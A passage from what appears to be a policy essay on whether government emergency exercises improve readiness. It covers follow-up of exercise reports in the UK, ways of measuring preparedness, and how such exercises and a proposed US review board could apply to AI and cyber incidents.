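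These cases show that identifying a problem is of little use unless somebody has the money, time and authority to correct it. They don't prove that exercises are useless, because people remember exercises that predicted a disaster the government then handled badly, but are much less likely to hear of one that led an agency to fix a contact list, after which the next emergency went smoothly.

### The sceptics' case, and some replies

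Exercises can reassure people without preparing them. Everyone in a tabletop exercise expects bad news, so it is natural to leave feeling capable. No-notice tests, including some at night, are a good remedy, as we saw from the Paris hospital where doctors had silenced their phones.

Independent evaluators can also help, since people who have spent months designing an exercise are unlikely to conclude that it was useless. The Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026) describes a similar approach to checking plans, a December 2025 pilot in which outside experts reviewed the government's preparations for the most serious national crises. Independent evaluators for an AI exercise may be as hard to find as independent scenario writers.

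Sceptics also worry that governments will rehearse the wrong event. Britain had prepared for an influenza pandemic when the coronavirus arrived. It now says its pandemic planning covers all five routes by which a disease can spread, so it should depend less on guessing the next virus. But varying the scenario also has a drawback. The Manchester hospitals benefited from rehearsing nearly the same attack that later happened, and a team that faces a different emergency every time may never become fast at handling any of them. A reasonable compromise is to keep the routine tasks the same and change only the scenario.

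The best-supported complaint is that nobody follows up the exercise reports. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) recommends that the UK hold a pandemic exercise at least every three years and create an independent statutory body for preparedness. The inquiry's *Inquiry Recommendations* also call for a public report within three months of every civil emergency exercise, unless national security prevents it, and a published plan for acting on the findings.

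The UK has since held Exercise Pegasus, its largest pandemic exercise. Early findings fed into a government strategy published in March 2026, which is a better start than Cygnus had. But the Cabinet Office doesn't expect to publish the full report until winter 2026, at least eight months after the early findings were available. The inquiry's three-month limit may be too short for an exercise that size, but a long delay makes it more likely that staff will move on and corrections will lose funding.

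Because a deadline for the report doesn't guarantee that anyone will fix anything, FEMA's exercise method also calls for named owners and a new test. Kathy Hsu recommends both in a FedScoop commentary, *Can government and industry prove they’re ready for a cyberattack?* (2026).

All these remedies make sense, but research hasn't shown which works best. *Systematic review on the current state of disaster preparation Simulation Exercises (SimEx)* notes that nobody knows whether one way of assessing exercises is better than another. Retesting corrections is probably the safest choice, because an agency at least learns whether a particular problem has gone away.

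### Can a government measure its readiness?

Governments often report how many people they have trained because this is easy to count. The UK's crisis management programme has taught more than 4,500 civil servants since 2023, including over 155 of the most senior officials. Training that many people is an achievement, but the total does not measure how much they remember.

Hsu proposes that agencies and the companies that run critical infrastructure agree in advance on what counts as success in a joint exercise. One organisation might consider a test successful when its software raises an alert, while another might do so only once the attacker has been stopped. Partners would decide what they expect to detect, how they would contain it and what evidence they would share. They would then record how long each decision took, whether the attack stopped and whether the other side received information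 it could use.

Shared criteria would suit AI incidents because much of the response depends on one organisation getting information from another. For example, an agency and an AI developer could agree that the developer will preserve its logs within an hour of a request. Running the same test with five developers would show which were slow. However, companies might agree only to targets they already know they can meet, or practise for the test and neglect everything else. It would therefore be sensible to have an outside body set some of the targets and to keep part of each test secret. There is no evidence yet that organisations which do well on such criteria do better in real attacks.

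The UK's National Capabilities Assessment is broader. It measures how well the government could handle the worst plausible version of each major emergency, and in 2026 it covered 23 capabilities. For the first time, the government also set up a dedicated team to challenge the results, with help from the Government Office for Science. This should make it harder for departments to overrate their own readiness. A separate assessment has looked at how ready local areas are for emergencies such as cyberattacks and power cuts, and has helped departments find gaps between local and national plans, which are clearly worth checking for after Cygnus.

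However, the national assessment is internal. The government says it is acting on the "systemic findings" but doesn't say what they are, so outsiders can't judge whether the 23 capabilities are adequate or whether the challenge team changed anyone's mind. The government could at least publish how many corrections it has agreed to make and how many it has finished.

The assessment is also a poor measure of readiness for AI incidents. Mengesha and colleagues note that the UK treats AI as a chronic risk, one that builds up slowly, rather than an acute emergency. They consider the assessment the UK's only current way to prepare across government for a sudden AI crisis, but say that it lacks a set of AI scenarios and that no organisation is responsible for working out what capabilities such a crisis would require. A department could therefore score well on telecoms or cyberattacks even if no one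 had checked whether it could find 20 AI specialists. Adding a few AI scenarios, including one that requires a call-up of outside experts, would be much cheaper than building a new system.

A reserve could also produce better evidence about its own training. If it can train only half its members this spring, it could choose them at random, then give all members the same unannounced test before the other half starts training. Comparing the two halves would show whether the training made people faster or more accurate. With a few dozen members, the comparison would detect only a large effect, and the test would still be an exercise rather than a real emergency. But this approach would cost little and avoid the main weakness of the Manchester survey, in which the people who had taken part in exercises may have differed in other ways from those who hadn't.

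Real incidents are the best test of whether exercises and training work, provided that somebody studies them. In November 2026, after a series of technology outages, US lawmakers from both parties proposed a board to review cyber and AI incidents (DiMolfetta (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*). Such a board could supply some of the evidence that exercise research lacks. It could ask, for example, whether anybody at OpenAI or in government used anything from CISA's 2024 tabletop exercise in responding to the Hugging Face break-in, and if not, why not.

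The board would see mostly failures, so it could more easily explain what went wrong than estimate how ready the country is. It would also depend on cooperation from companies that may be facing lawsuits. An earlier US board for cyber incidents couldn't compel companies to give evidence, and the administration dismissed its members in January 2025. A new board would be more useful if Congress gave it the power to demand records, protected its members from sudden dismissal and required agencies to report a year later which recommendations they had carried out.
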